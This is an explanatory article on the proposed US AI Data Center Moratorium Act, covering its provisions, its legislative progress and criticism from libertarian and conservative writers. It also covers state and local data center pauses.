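# Free-market and conservative criticism of the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez data center moratorium bill

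## What the moratorium bill says

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 in the Senate, H.R. 9442 in the House) is a US bill that would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes certain laws on AI. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced it on 25 March 2026. Libertarian and conservative writers attacked it almost immediately, on grounds including consumer prices, Chinese competition and censorship. Many of their criticisms depend on the bill's exact wording, which at least one of its defenders has misstated.

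An AI data center houses computers that train or run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data until it performs well, and running it means answering users' requests. Both require specialized chips, which are installed in servers kept in tall metal cabinets called racks. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the densest racks need liquid piped past the components instead of the cold air used in older data centers. A typical AI-focused site uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). Sites this large are a tempting target for anyone who wants to slow AI down because they need land, permits and a grid connection, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to monitor.

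### From an environmental campaign to a bill

The idea came from environmentalists. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch first called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed it out of hand. On 8 December the group sent Congress a letter with more than 230 signatories, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility (*230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2025). The letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), blamed the AI and cryptocurrency boom for rising power demand, fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and higher electricity prices. It argued that these problems compounded the harm AI was already doing to society, such as lost jobs and social instability.

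Sanders took up the demand eight days later, mostly for different reasons. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). Tom's Hardware described a video he posted in which he asked who was pushing AI so aggressively and what it would mean for the working class, and worried about children who get their emotional support from chatbots. He addressed power and water more directly in February 2026, when the mayor of Denver announced a local moratorium. In his statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs but added that these were "not the only reasons." He also recalled that people had thought his proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite" a few months before.

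The bill reflects both of its origins. Some of its conditions concern electricity bills and the environment, and could have come from the December letter. Others concern AI safety and jobs, and are unrelated to where data centers are built.

### Which sites it covers

Under Section 3(a) of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), as introduced, a site can count as an AI data center in two ways.

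First, a site counts if its owner or operator uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale." The text does not define "at scale" or set a minimum size, so a fairly small server room that serves a chatbot to many customers might qualify, depending on how a regulator or court interpreted the phrase.

The second test is based on hardware and doesn't mention AI. A site counts if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid. Twenty megawatts is enough for a thousand such racks, before any allowance for cooling. It is also well below the demand of the Associated Press's typical AI site, which uses as much power as 100,000 homes, or about 120 megawatts if an average American home draws very roughly 1.2 kilowatts. A big liquid-cooled supercomputer used only to forecast the weather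 would meet this test, and so would a bitcoin mine that immerses its machines in coolant. The bill has no exception for universities, hospitals or federal laboratories.

Connected or neighboring sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a campus among subsidiaries.

### What it stops

If the bill became law, construction or upgrading of "new or existing" AI data centers could not "commence or proceed" from that day. The word "proceed" covers work in progress, so a contractor halfway through a building would have to stop. Section 3(b) has no exemption for projects that already have permits, no hardship waiver and no expiry date.

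The bill also does not define "upgrading." Since section 3(a) counts equipment and server racks as part of the data center, replacing a hall of old chips with faster ones looks like an upgrade. Replacing a failed server with an identical one probably isn't, though the text is unclear.

The section does not require operating data centers to shut down, and companies could keep training and selling models on the machines they have. The bill sets no fine for breaking the ban. The Secretary of Energy would enforce it and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

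### What would lift the ban

The moratorium would last until Congress enacted "1 or more laws" that ensure all of the following:

- **(A)** The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity."
- **(B)** The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers and not only the owners of big technology companies. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and some means of sharing the companies' wealth with the public.
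- **(C)** Every AI data center that anyone builds or upgrades after the moratorium meets five rules. It must not raise consumers' utility bills. It must not worsen climate change or harm the environment. The affected communities must have the power to approve or reject it. It must receive no government subsidy. It must create union jobs with strong labor standards.

On top of these, under section 3(b)(2), one of the laws must contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium."

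The newsletter The Dossier attacks condition (A), pre-release approval, as a form of censorship. The legislation does not name the reviewing agency or define an "artificial intelligence product." The rules in (C), as written, have no qualifiers such as "significantly" or "unreasonably," so a new site must not increase bills at all. The community veto in (C) would apply only after the moratorium ended. Until then, a town that wanted a data center could not have one, which is part of the libertarian magazine Reason's complaint about local choice.

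The moratorium would end only once Congress satisfies (A), (B) and (C), because the bill joins them with "and." The phrase "1 or more laws" means that Congress may do this in one statute or several. A law that only banned subsidies for data centers would not end the moratorium. *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, a sympathetic article in the Substack newsletter scienceandpower, scolded the bill's critics for not having read it, but made the bill seem far milder than it is by saying the ban would end once Congress passed "at least one of eight realistic kinds of law." The eight presumably come from counting (A), the two parts of (B) and the five rules in (C).

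The newsletter also quotes the words "expressly terminates the moratorium" as though any qualifying law would automatically end the ban. In the bill, those words describe a clause that Congress would have to write. The newsletter denies that the bill demands any assurance about "the future of humanity," but that phrase appears in condition (A).

One law would be enough to end the moratorium, though not in the sense the newsletter means. Congress cannot bind itself by ordinary statute, so a later law could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. Conditions (A) to (C) are therefore legally weaker than they look. Their force is political, since they set out what the sponsors want in return for letting construction resume. The termination clause also keeps the ban in place until Congress states in law that it is over. This avoids a dispute over whether a given law really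 does "ensure" that workers benefit from AI, which lawyers could argue about for years.

### The reports and the export controls

Section 3(c) is one of two other parts of the bill that do not depend on the moratorium. It requires the Secretary of Energy to publish a quarterly report with figures on each AI data center's water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, noise, cooling chemicals, wages, jobs, financing, and agreements with utilities and governments. This requirement has no end date. Each report must also include a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidy, which sites that already receive state tax breaks could hardly give. The bill does not specify what happens in that case.

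Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws "comparable" to those in conditions (A) to (C). The term covers semiconductors, integrated circuits and anything that contains them, including computers and networking equipment. But the prohibition applies only to hardware for an AI data center, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, so a shipment of office laptops could go ahead. It also applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

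Section 4 bases its export controls only on whether a country has the required laws, and it names no countries. The United States itself would fail that test on the day the bill passed, since the moratorium is meant to hold until Congress enacts those laws. Britain and Japan would presumably fail it along with China. The termination clause does not cover section 4, so the export controls would continue after building resumed at home. Section 4 also uses the term "artificial intelligence data center" without defining it, which appears to be a drafting slip, because the definition in section 3 applies only to that section.

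### The text and the summary

Much of the press coverage quotes the sponsors' five-page summary, *Section by Section*, instead of the bill, and the two differ in ways that matter to the later arguments. The summary describes a moratorium on "all new AI data center projects," but the bill also stops upgrades to existing sites. According to the summary, the laws lifting the ban must include the listed safeguards but are "not limited to" them, which makes the list sound open-ended. The bill's list is closed. On exports, the summary mentions "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware," which could easily be read as a few top-end processors, but the bill does not limit its restrictions to advanced or American-made chips. The summary also says builders should "use union labor," while the bill calls for the data center to create union jobs and for the standards to include project labor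 agreements (contracts that fix the terms of work on a whole building project in advance).

The differences between the summary and the bill look like the result of shortening, not deception. But critics and defenders who quote the summary may be arguing about a provision that is slightly stronger or weaker than the one in the bill.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the bill as a way to gain time. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Sanders's office, Sanders argued that Congress is "way behind" in understanding AI and that a "handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" should not make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. He wanted public debate and democratic oversight first. He had described the dangers more specifically in his February statement, which said that AI would probably eliminate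 tens of millions of jobs and that some experts feared it could become smarter than humans and escape their control.

Ocasio-Cortez argued that people were already suffering harm because there was no federal law on AI. She cited surveillance of Americans by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with the help of AI companies, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and rising electric bills near data centers.

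The bill's findings try to make the same case by quoting industry leaders. They quote Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Larry Ellison and other executives on the jobs AI will destroy or the surveillance it will allow, and give the net worth of the richest, including $826.6 billion for Musk. They also cite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are quoted as saying they would favor a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in. The sponsors address that condition in Section 4, which would withhold American hardware from countries without similar safeguards. The release claims that by doing this, the bill "will stop a global race."

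The release calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI," but the text pauses data center construction, and a company that already has large data centers could keep developing AI in them. Nor would a construction ban take down deepfakes. The bill makes more sense as leverage. AI companies badly want to build, so a halt gives them and their allies in Congress a reason to accept rules they would otherwise resist. The sponsors do not put it quite that way, but both center their arguments on stopping construction "until" conditions are met, which is how the bill works.

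### Where the bill stands

Sanders, the only sponsor, introduced S. 4214 on the day of the announcement, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists no action after that. Daly wrote on the day the bill was introduced that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber and that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea.

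Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 24 June, three months after the Senate version, with nine Democratic cosponsors: Jim McGovern, Rashida Tlaib, Bonnie Watson Coleman, Adelita Grijalva, Terri Sewell, Jesús García, Dan Goldman, Steve Cohen and André Carson. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and, because of the export clause, also to Foreign Affairs. Its operative wording is the same as the Senate's. The March press release listed "the future of humanity" among the things AI products must not threaten. Ocasio-Cortez's release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", though the bill still includes the phrase about humanity. By late summer five more Democrats had signed on, including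 Maxine Waters of California. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists fifteen sponsors in all, none of them Republican.

The bill's most useful ally outside that list is Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce. Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* that he endorsed a national moratorium the same day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill. A month later, he was more cautious, telling Siegel for *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026) that he would first try for federal "guardrails" on pollution, siting and electricity costs, with a moratorium as the threat if that failed. The party's leaders were even more cautious. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told union officials that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

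After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, Sanders wrote that there were "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver," according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). On 17 November, McGovern, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy and Will Lawrence, called for a national moratorium at a Food & Water Watch event outside the Capitol (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The next day, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of Energy and Commerce, remained firmly opposed.

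Guthrie's opposition is enough to keep H.R. 9442 in committee for the few weeks this Congress has left. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then expires. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would then have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers, and could change the text. Pallone is the likely next chairman of the House committee that would receive the House bill. If both chambers passed the legislation, it would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

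## Reason: harm to consumers and to local choice

Reason is an American libertarian magazine that usually opposes limits on what people may build on their own land. Its article *AI Relies on Data Centers*, by Jack Nicastro, attacked the moratorium bill on 26 March 2026, the day after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it. Nicastro argued mainly that the bill would make Americans poorer and take away their right to decide what suits their own neighborhoods. The second argument has since become awkward for free-market writers, because many communities have used that right to reject data centers.

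### Who gains when AI companies profit

According to Nicastro, Sanders assumes that only the owners of Big Tech will gain from AI unless the government steps in. Nicastro replies that people buy a service only when it is worth more to them than its price, so a company that makes money from willing customers has also made them better off. He makes an exception for taxpayer subsidies, which can sustain a company without benefiting taxpayers, and says the bill would "rightly outlaw" them.

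Economists call the customer's part of the gain consumer surplus. If a bookkeeper pays $20 a month for a chatbot and would have paid up to $100, the surplus is $80 a month. The reasoning holds for the buyer and seller, but the sponsors worry mostly about other people. A clerk who loses her job because her employer buys the chatbot gets no share of the employer's surplus, and neither does a family that lives next to the data center and hears its fans.

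Nicastro also writes that "virtually every American with a retirement account" profits from owning part of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. He gives no figures, but the claim is probably close to true as worded, since an ordinary fund that tracks the US stock market holds all six. But only a little over half of American families had a retirement account in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, and the richest tenth of households own well over four-fifths of all shares by value.

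If a worker has $20,000 in a fund and these companies make up a quarter of it, a 20 percent rise in their shares would earn the worker $1,000, which would not replace a lost salary. Nicastro is right that the gains reach far beyond the five owners Sanders names. But Sanders's demand that companies share their wealth is about how evenly the gains spread, and retirement accounts are weak evidence on that.

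Nicastro says little about how a construction ban would hurt the people who use AI. Jeffrey Depp addressed this in August on Truth on the Market, a blog about law and economics. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) argues that demand for computing persists when a government forbids new data centers, so existing ones become more valuable and new competitors find it harder to enter the market. He suggests that a policy meant to restrain the largest technology companies could become "Big Tech's best moat."

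This objection applies well to the moratorium bill, which lets companies keep running the data centers they already have. A start-up that needed more compute could not build its own data center and would have to rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft at prices raised by the shortage. The ban on upgrades would hurt those companies too, but they would still own most of the machines. The sponsors want to reduce the power of these firms, so the objection should trouble them more than anything in Nicastro's article. Depp weakens it by not estimating how far prices would rise, and the increase would depend heavily on how long the ban lasted.

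### Loudoun County's windfall

Nicastro argues that data centers help their neighbors, citing Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told him that revenue from data centers had helped the county cut its tax on residents' cars. He also cites his colleague Christian Britschgi's claim that data center owners pay for new power plants, which can lower electricity prices.

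Loudoun County collects about $895 million a year in taxes from data centers, or $26 for every dollar it spends on services for them, according to *Big Tech Lost in Monterey Park*, a paper from the free-market Pacific Research Institute. The institute adds that this revenue has helped keep the county's property taxes below its neighbors' for a decade. The ratio is so high because data centers are full of expensive servers, which are taxed as property, and add no children to the county's schools.

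The Piedmont Environmental Council, a local conservation group that wants tighter limits on the industry, reports in *Data Centers in Loudoun* that data centers supply 38 percent of the county's general fund revenue. If that figure and the think tank's are both right and cover similar years, the general fund takes in about $2.4 billion. The think tank's further claim that data center taxes nearly match the county's "entire operating budget" must then rest on a narrower budget, perhaps one without the schools.

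The same group also lists the demands the county has had to meet. Electricity demand in Loudoun rose from 1 gigawatt in 2018 to 5.33 gigawatts in 2025, nearly a quarter of the load the utility Dominion Energy serves in Virginia. The data centers' use of drinking water tripled in four years, to almost 952 million gallons. In W.Media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*, county supervisor Juli Briskman said residents were tired of the noise and the look of the buildings and worried about power lines, utility costs and air quality.

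On 17 November 2026, Loudoun County's Board of Supervisors voted for a pause on data centers. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) reports a ten-month halt to applications, while *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) reports a twelve-month pause that includes electrical substations. Reason complained that the board approved the pause even though data centers had cut residents' tax rates and funded their schools.

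Loudoun's example therefore doesn't clearly support either side. Its board wanted a pause even though no county has more experience of the benefits. But the county kept its existing data centers and their tax revenue while it finished writing rules for new ones. The moratorium bill would be harder on the county's finances because it would also stop upgrades. Virginia's counties tax computer equipment on a value that falls with age, so Loudoun's revenue would probably shrink if companies could not replace old servers with better ones.

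### Jobs and subsidies

In *A.I. NIMBYs*, published on 10 April, Reason's features editor Peter Suderman (2026) called the opposition to data centers "mostly incoherent." (NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard.") He wrote that data centers tend to bring growth and well-paid blue-collar jobs, and he recounted with amusement the story of an Ohio woman who asks ChatGPT every night for help in stopping one near her home.

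Most of those jobs are in construction. A $550 million project in Jay, Maine, would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, according to Governor Janet Mills. The developer estimates as many as 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. That is $3.7 million to $5.5 million of investment per permanent job. The site once held a paper mill that employed over 1,000 people, but the mill closed in 2023 and earlier plans to reuse it failed, so the town is choosing between 100 permanent jobs and an empty site.

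National job totals look far larger. A Cato Institute post on construction bans cites a study estimating that building data centers could create 4.7 million construction and skilled trade jobs. Depp quotes the accounting firm PwC's finding that the industry supported 5.5 million American jobs in 2024, but explains that only about 1 million of those people worked directly in the industry, broadly defined. The others worked for suppliers or for businesses where these workers spend their wages. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned the PwC study. Depp also accepts that finished data centers employ few people for the land they occupy.

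A national moratorium would hurt construction workers first, because it would stop half-finished projects on the day it became law. Its sponsors want union jobs at any site companies build later, but those jobs would not help an electrician who is out of work in the meantime.

Subsidies are a bigger problem for Nicastro's argument, because his claim that companies profit only when the public does holds only if there are no subsidies. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of its exemption at close to $1 billion in fiscal year 2023, about as much as Loudoun now collects from its data centers in a year. Loudoun's accounts can look so good partly because the whole state bears the cost of the exemption while the county gets the revenue.

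It is debatable whether such an exemption is a subsidy. Many economists think sales taxes should fall on consumers, not on business equipment, and Reason has said politicians are trying to exclude data centers from "run-of-the-mill tax exemptions." The moratorium bill bars any "government subsidy" for future sites but does not define the term, so Congress would have to decide whether it covers such exemptions.

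Other free-market writers are stricter than Reason about subsidies. Depp wants lawmakers to repeal any data center exemption that a neutral tax system could not justify, because "corporate welfare deserves no free-market defense." The Beacon Center of Tennessee, a think tank, opposes both subsidies and bans and would instead have neighbors sue data centers that harm them. These critics nearly agree with Sanders on subsidies, which Congress or a state could end without stopping construction. Maine has already barred data centers from its business development tax incentives, according to the governor's office in *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

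### Can towns already refuse?

Nicastro's second complaint rests on the claim that towns can already keep out data centers their residents do not want. He cites Prince George's County, Maryland, which stopped issuing construction permits for data centers in September 2025 after more than 20,000 people signed a petition. He also cites Atlanta, which has required special permits since late 2024, and two neighboring counties that added restrictions in 2025. He quotes Ocasio-Cortez, who said at the bill's announcement that more than 100 communities in 12 states had local moratoriums.

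The number of municipalities with local moratoriums had grown to 116 by the end of June 2026, according to the Cato Institute. Some places have gone further, such as Groton, Connecticut, which banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, about the size of a small supermarket, according to AI Now Institute's *Prohibit or Restrict Data Center Development*. Opposition also crosses party lines. The Pacific Research Institute mentions rejections in the same week in heavily Democratic Ferguson, Missouri, and heavily Republican Wichita Falls, Texas.

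But the power to refuse a data center varies more from place to place than Nicastro suggests. Five days after Nicastro's piece, his colleague Britschgi (2026) reported in *Live Free or Ban Data Centers* that many rural counties in southeastern Ohio have no zoning, so officials there have little ability to block a data center. He argued that data centers do not give off fumes or crowd the roads, so residents who want to stop one usually need zoning rules that control what kinds of buildings go where.

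Even where zoning exists, it may already allow a data center. Many codes let owners build certain things "by right," which means a project that follows the rules needs no vote. Loudoun allowed data centers by right in parts of the county until March 2025. Neighboring Prince William County did not vote to end automatic approvals until September 2026 (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). Residents who discover a project late may find that their county can't reject it without first changing the law.

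State law limits how local governments can restrict data centers. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state grants them. Maryland's counties have wider "home rule" authority, a difference the law firm Venable describes in *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). Montgomery County, Maryland, was able to pause permit applications for six months by executive order. Several places in Virginia amended their zoning instead, although Front Royal and others adopted outright pauses.

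### The federalism argument

Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, objected more generally, telling Nicastro that the bill would deprive states and communities of "their longstanding role" in determining what infrastructure goes up within their borders. American states hold "police powers," a broad authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. They use this authority to zone land and regulate where power plants go, and they delegate much of it to counties and towns. In his view, the federal government should lead on innovation and national priorities while states control the local effects of infrastructure.

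The Cato Institute takes nearly the same position. It thinks AI policy should mostly be federal because AI products cross state lines, but it considers data centers a local matter. It calls a national moratorium an "extraordinary reach" into decisions about individual plots of land and fears that Congress would not stop at data centers. It also argues that communities know their own circumstances best, since some may want the tax revenue and jobs while others prefer quiet.

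Frazier and Cato argue about who ought to decide, and the sponsors can respond by pointing to the community veto in condition (C) of the U.S. Senate text. Neither Frazier nor Cato claims that the bill is unconstitutional. Congress has wide power over interstate commerce, and a court would probably let it ban the construction of buildings that serve customers across the country.

Nicastro lists that veto among the bill's demands. A few paragraphs later he writes that a national moratorium "robs Americans of the right to choose what best suits their neighborhoods." He does not try to reconcile the two points, but they are mostly compatible because the veto would start only after the moratorium ended. An unzoned county in Ohio would then gain the power to refuse data centers. The complaint about local choice is therefore a strong objection to the moratorium but a much weaker one to the rules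 that would replace it.

Under those rules, a willing town still could not accept a data center that received a subsidy or raised anyone's electricity bill, even if its residents wanted the tax revenue. The bill also does not say which communities count as "affected." If the term covers the next town downstream or everyone on the same power grid, and not just the host town, a single refusal might stop a project that the host had approved. Congress would also be overriding states that prefer to decide such matters themselves.

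The sponsors could have answered much of the objection by exempting any data center whose host community agreed to it. But companies would then have built in the willing towns, and they would have had little reason to accept federal approval of AI products or a plan to share their wealth. To put pressure on companies, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez need the ban to cover places that want data centers, and people in towns like Jay would bear much of the resulting harm.

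### Are there enough rules already?

In *Data center bans don't protect communities. They paralyze them*, a Washington Examiner op-ed of 23 May 2026, Robert Mayo, a researcher at North Dakota State University, criticizes the bill. He argues that moratoriums rest on the false premise that data centers are unregulated, and lists the Clean Air Act, the National Environmental Policy Act and the Endangered Species Act as federal environmental laws that apply to them. Illinois requires community impact assessments, and Oregon makes large energy users pay their share of grid upgrades. At least 18 states have created separate electricity rates for large customers.

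Mayo's best evidence is two cases in North Dakota. In Williston, Atlas Power built a data center 800 feet from homes, overloaded the local grid and ignored the neighbors until the county commission voted unanimously to cut its power. In Ellendale, Applied Digital chose a remote site and held town meetings before building. It bought wind power that had no other outlet, which reduced local electricity costs by $5 million in one year. A blanket ban would have stopped both projects, although only the one in Williston caused trouble.

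The comparison is a good argument for judging projects one at a time, but weaker evidence that existing rules suffice, since Williston's residents had to live with the problem before anyone acted. Some of Mayo's list is also weaker than it appears. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their own decisions, so a private data center on private land may never trigger it. He counts more than 300 data center bills in state legislatures, but bills have no legal force until they pass. None of the laws he names addresses unsafe AI products or lost jobs, the subjects of two of the moratorium bill's three groups of conditions.

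Mayo would prefer to follow South Dakota, whose legislature rejected a moratorium and passed a "Data Center Bill of Rights." The law makes large facilities cover their own costs and lets local governments regulate or block them. These provisions overlap with two of Sanders's rules for future data centers, on consumers' bills and community approval, and South Dakota adopted them without halting construction.

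### When a state orders the pause

If critics object to the moratorium bill mainly because they think the federal government should not make local decisions, they should find a state pause easier to accept. Two states have tested whether they do.

Maine was the first state to act. Its House of Representatives passed LD 307 on 6 April, less than two weeks after Sanders introduced his bill, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). At least eleven other states were considering similar measures. Maine's bill would have frozen permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, while a 13-member council studied where they should go. Unlike the federal bill, it had an end date, and the council had to report well before then. But the freeze covered municipal permits as well as state ones, so, like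 the federal bill, it would have taken the decision away from towns.

Maine Governor Mills, a Democrat, vetoed her state's moratorium bill on 24 April, even though she thought a moratorium was "appropriate" given what large data centers had done in other states. In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she objected that lawmakers had refused to exempt a project in Jay that the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all supported. She would have signed the bill with that exemption. Nearly every Democratic legislator had voted for the bill, but supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override her veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

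Supporters of the pause did not believe her. Seth Berry, who runs the advocacy group Our Power, called the concerns about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse" in Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). He predicted that residents would now fight data centers "community by community." Whatever her motives, Mills had raised the same objection as Frazier and cited a specific town as an example, while favoring a moratorium in the rest of the state.

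On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Before that bill reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July that made New York the first state with a moratorium. Her order is milder than the bill, pausing only state environmental permits for up to a year, and only for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Towns keep their zoning powers, but a town's approval is not enough for a builder who also needs a state permit.

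Some New York lawmakers think Hochul's order is too weak. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that their own bill was still on its way to her desk in early December.

Free-market groups attacked New York's order about as fiercely as they had attacked Sanders. The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* argued that the state would lose investment, jobs and tax revenue. R Street's Adam Thierer had already told Nicastro that the federal bill would give China the lead in AI. *New York's Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake*, in the Manhattan Institute's City Journal, called the order a message to investors to "build somewhere else." Reason said it "buys time for the state to create a convoluted regulatory regime."

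Depp criticizes both parties. He objects to New York's order and to one from Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state had completed an audit. Depp argues that no official, federal or local, knows enough to decide whether an industry should stop growing. He would let local governments enforce neutral rules on noise, traffic or wastewater that apply equally to a chemical plant, a test many local moratoriums would fail. He opposes a special permit system for data centers, or a public hearing that turns into a "referendum on AI itself."

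The Cato Institute comes closest to holding a consistent position on local choice. It faults "state and federal government intrusion", including both state incentives and state bans, for making it harder for communities to find the right balance. It also considers construction moratoriums bad policy, but that is compatible with believing that towns should be free to adopt them.

Britschgi is less willing to let towns decide. In January, before the bill existed, he criticized Kansas City for requiring its council to approve larger data centers one by one, and Loudoun for giving its board a similar veto. He warned that the backlash "could strangle this growing industry" (Britschgi, 2026, *The Great Zoning Crackdown on Data Centers*). In a March article on Ohio, he wrote that zoning is "a perfect tool for stopping almost everything," and that people who want freedom on their own land must usually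 tolerate what their neighbors build. On this view, the choice belongs to the landowner, and a town council has little more right to interfere than Congress does.

A libertarian can still have a good reason to dislike a national ban more than a local one. If Kansas City turns a data center away, the developer can try another city, and Kansas City loses the taxes. Under the moratorium bill, the developer would have nowhere else in the country to go. This is an argument for competition between places, though, and it does little to address the concerns of people who do not want a data center nearby. When voters approved local bans in November, Reason observed that many of their towns had no existing or planned data centers.

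## The Blaze: would the bill shut down AI?

Blaze News, part of a conservative media company that the broadcaster Glenn Beck founded, covered the moratorium bill on the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it. *'We are totally unprepared'* (2026), a short article by staff writer Carlos Garcia, has a headline about a law "to shut down future AI data centers." The phrase "shut down" is imprecise because those data centers don't exist yet, but the headline refers to future data centers rather than AI itself, which makes it more accurate on that point than some of the criticism that followed.

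Garcia doesn't argue against the bill himself, but his hostility shows in the phrase "two leftist members of Congress" and in how he ends the article, with a rebuttal from John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, who called a moratorium "China First." In between, he quotes Sanders at some length, lists nearby residents' complaints about data centers' water and electricity use, chemicals and effect on their quality of life, and gives defenders of AI one sentence.

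Garcia writes that the sponsors claim data centers "destroy jobs and American attention spans," but in the February interview he cites, Sanders was worried about what AI would do to jobs and young people. Garcia mistakenly treats data centers and AI as the same thing, and two weeks later two free-market writers based an argument on equating them.

### "Pausing data centers is pausing AI"

Kevin Frazier, who made the federalism argument to Reason, works at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit run by Chris Koopman that promotes new technologies. In their Tribune News Service column, *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier (2026) call the bill "a naked effort to pause AI altogether." They argue that computing is the foundation of AI development, so anyone who limits it is rationing progress.

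Most of the column is about an open letter from March 2023. Just over 31,000 people signed it, asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No pause followed, and Koopman and Frazier count six six-month periods since then and say the signatories have been "wrong six times over." They argue that models improved, nothing fundamental broke, and developers learned to make AI safer by releasing it and fixing what went wrong. They add that nobody used the time to propose a workable system of regulation.

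They are right that the bill grew out of the letter, which its findings quote at length. But the quoted passage is about whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization," and a risk can be real without coming true in three years. The charge that nobody proposed any rules is also too strong. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, though Koopman and Frazier might not call them feasible. Even if the letter was a mistake, that is relevant to whether AI needs a pause, but it doesn't show that a construction ban would cause one.

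The sponsors claim something weaker than a shutdown. The release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office uses the word "pause," but says the bill would slow AI down to "give democracy a chance to catch up." In August Sanders went further and called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control," a demand he would hardly have needed to make if the bill already covered it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that the outlet asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates separately about halting AI and about the data center moratorium. None embraced halting the technology. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed out that she leads the moratorium bill in the House, and declined to comment on halting AI.

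AI companies have since paused or postponed some training themselves. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company had temporarily paused some training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A company can pause training without pausing data center construction, and under the moratorium bill it could keep training models while construction was halted.

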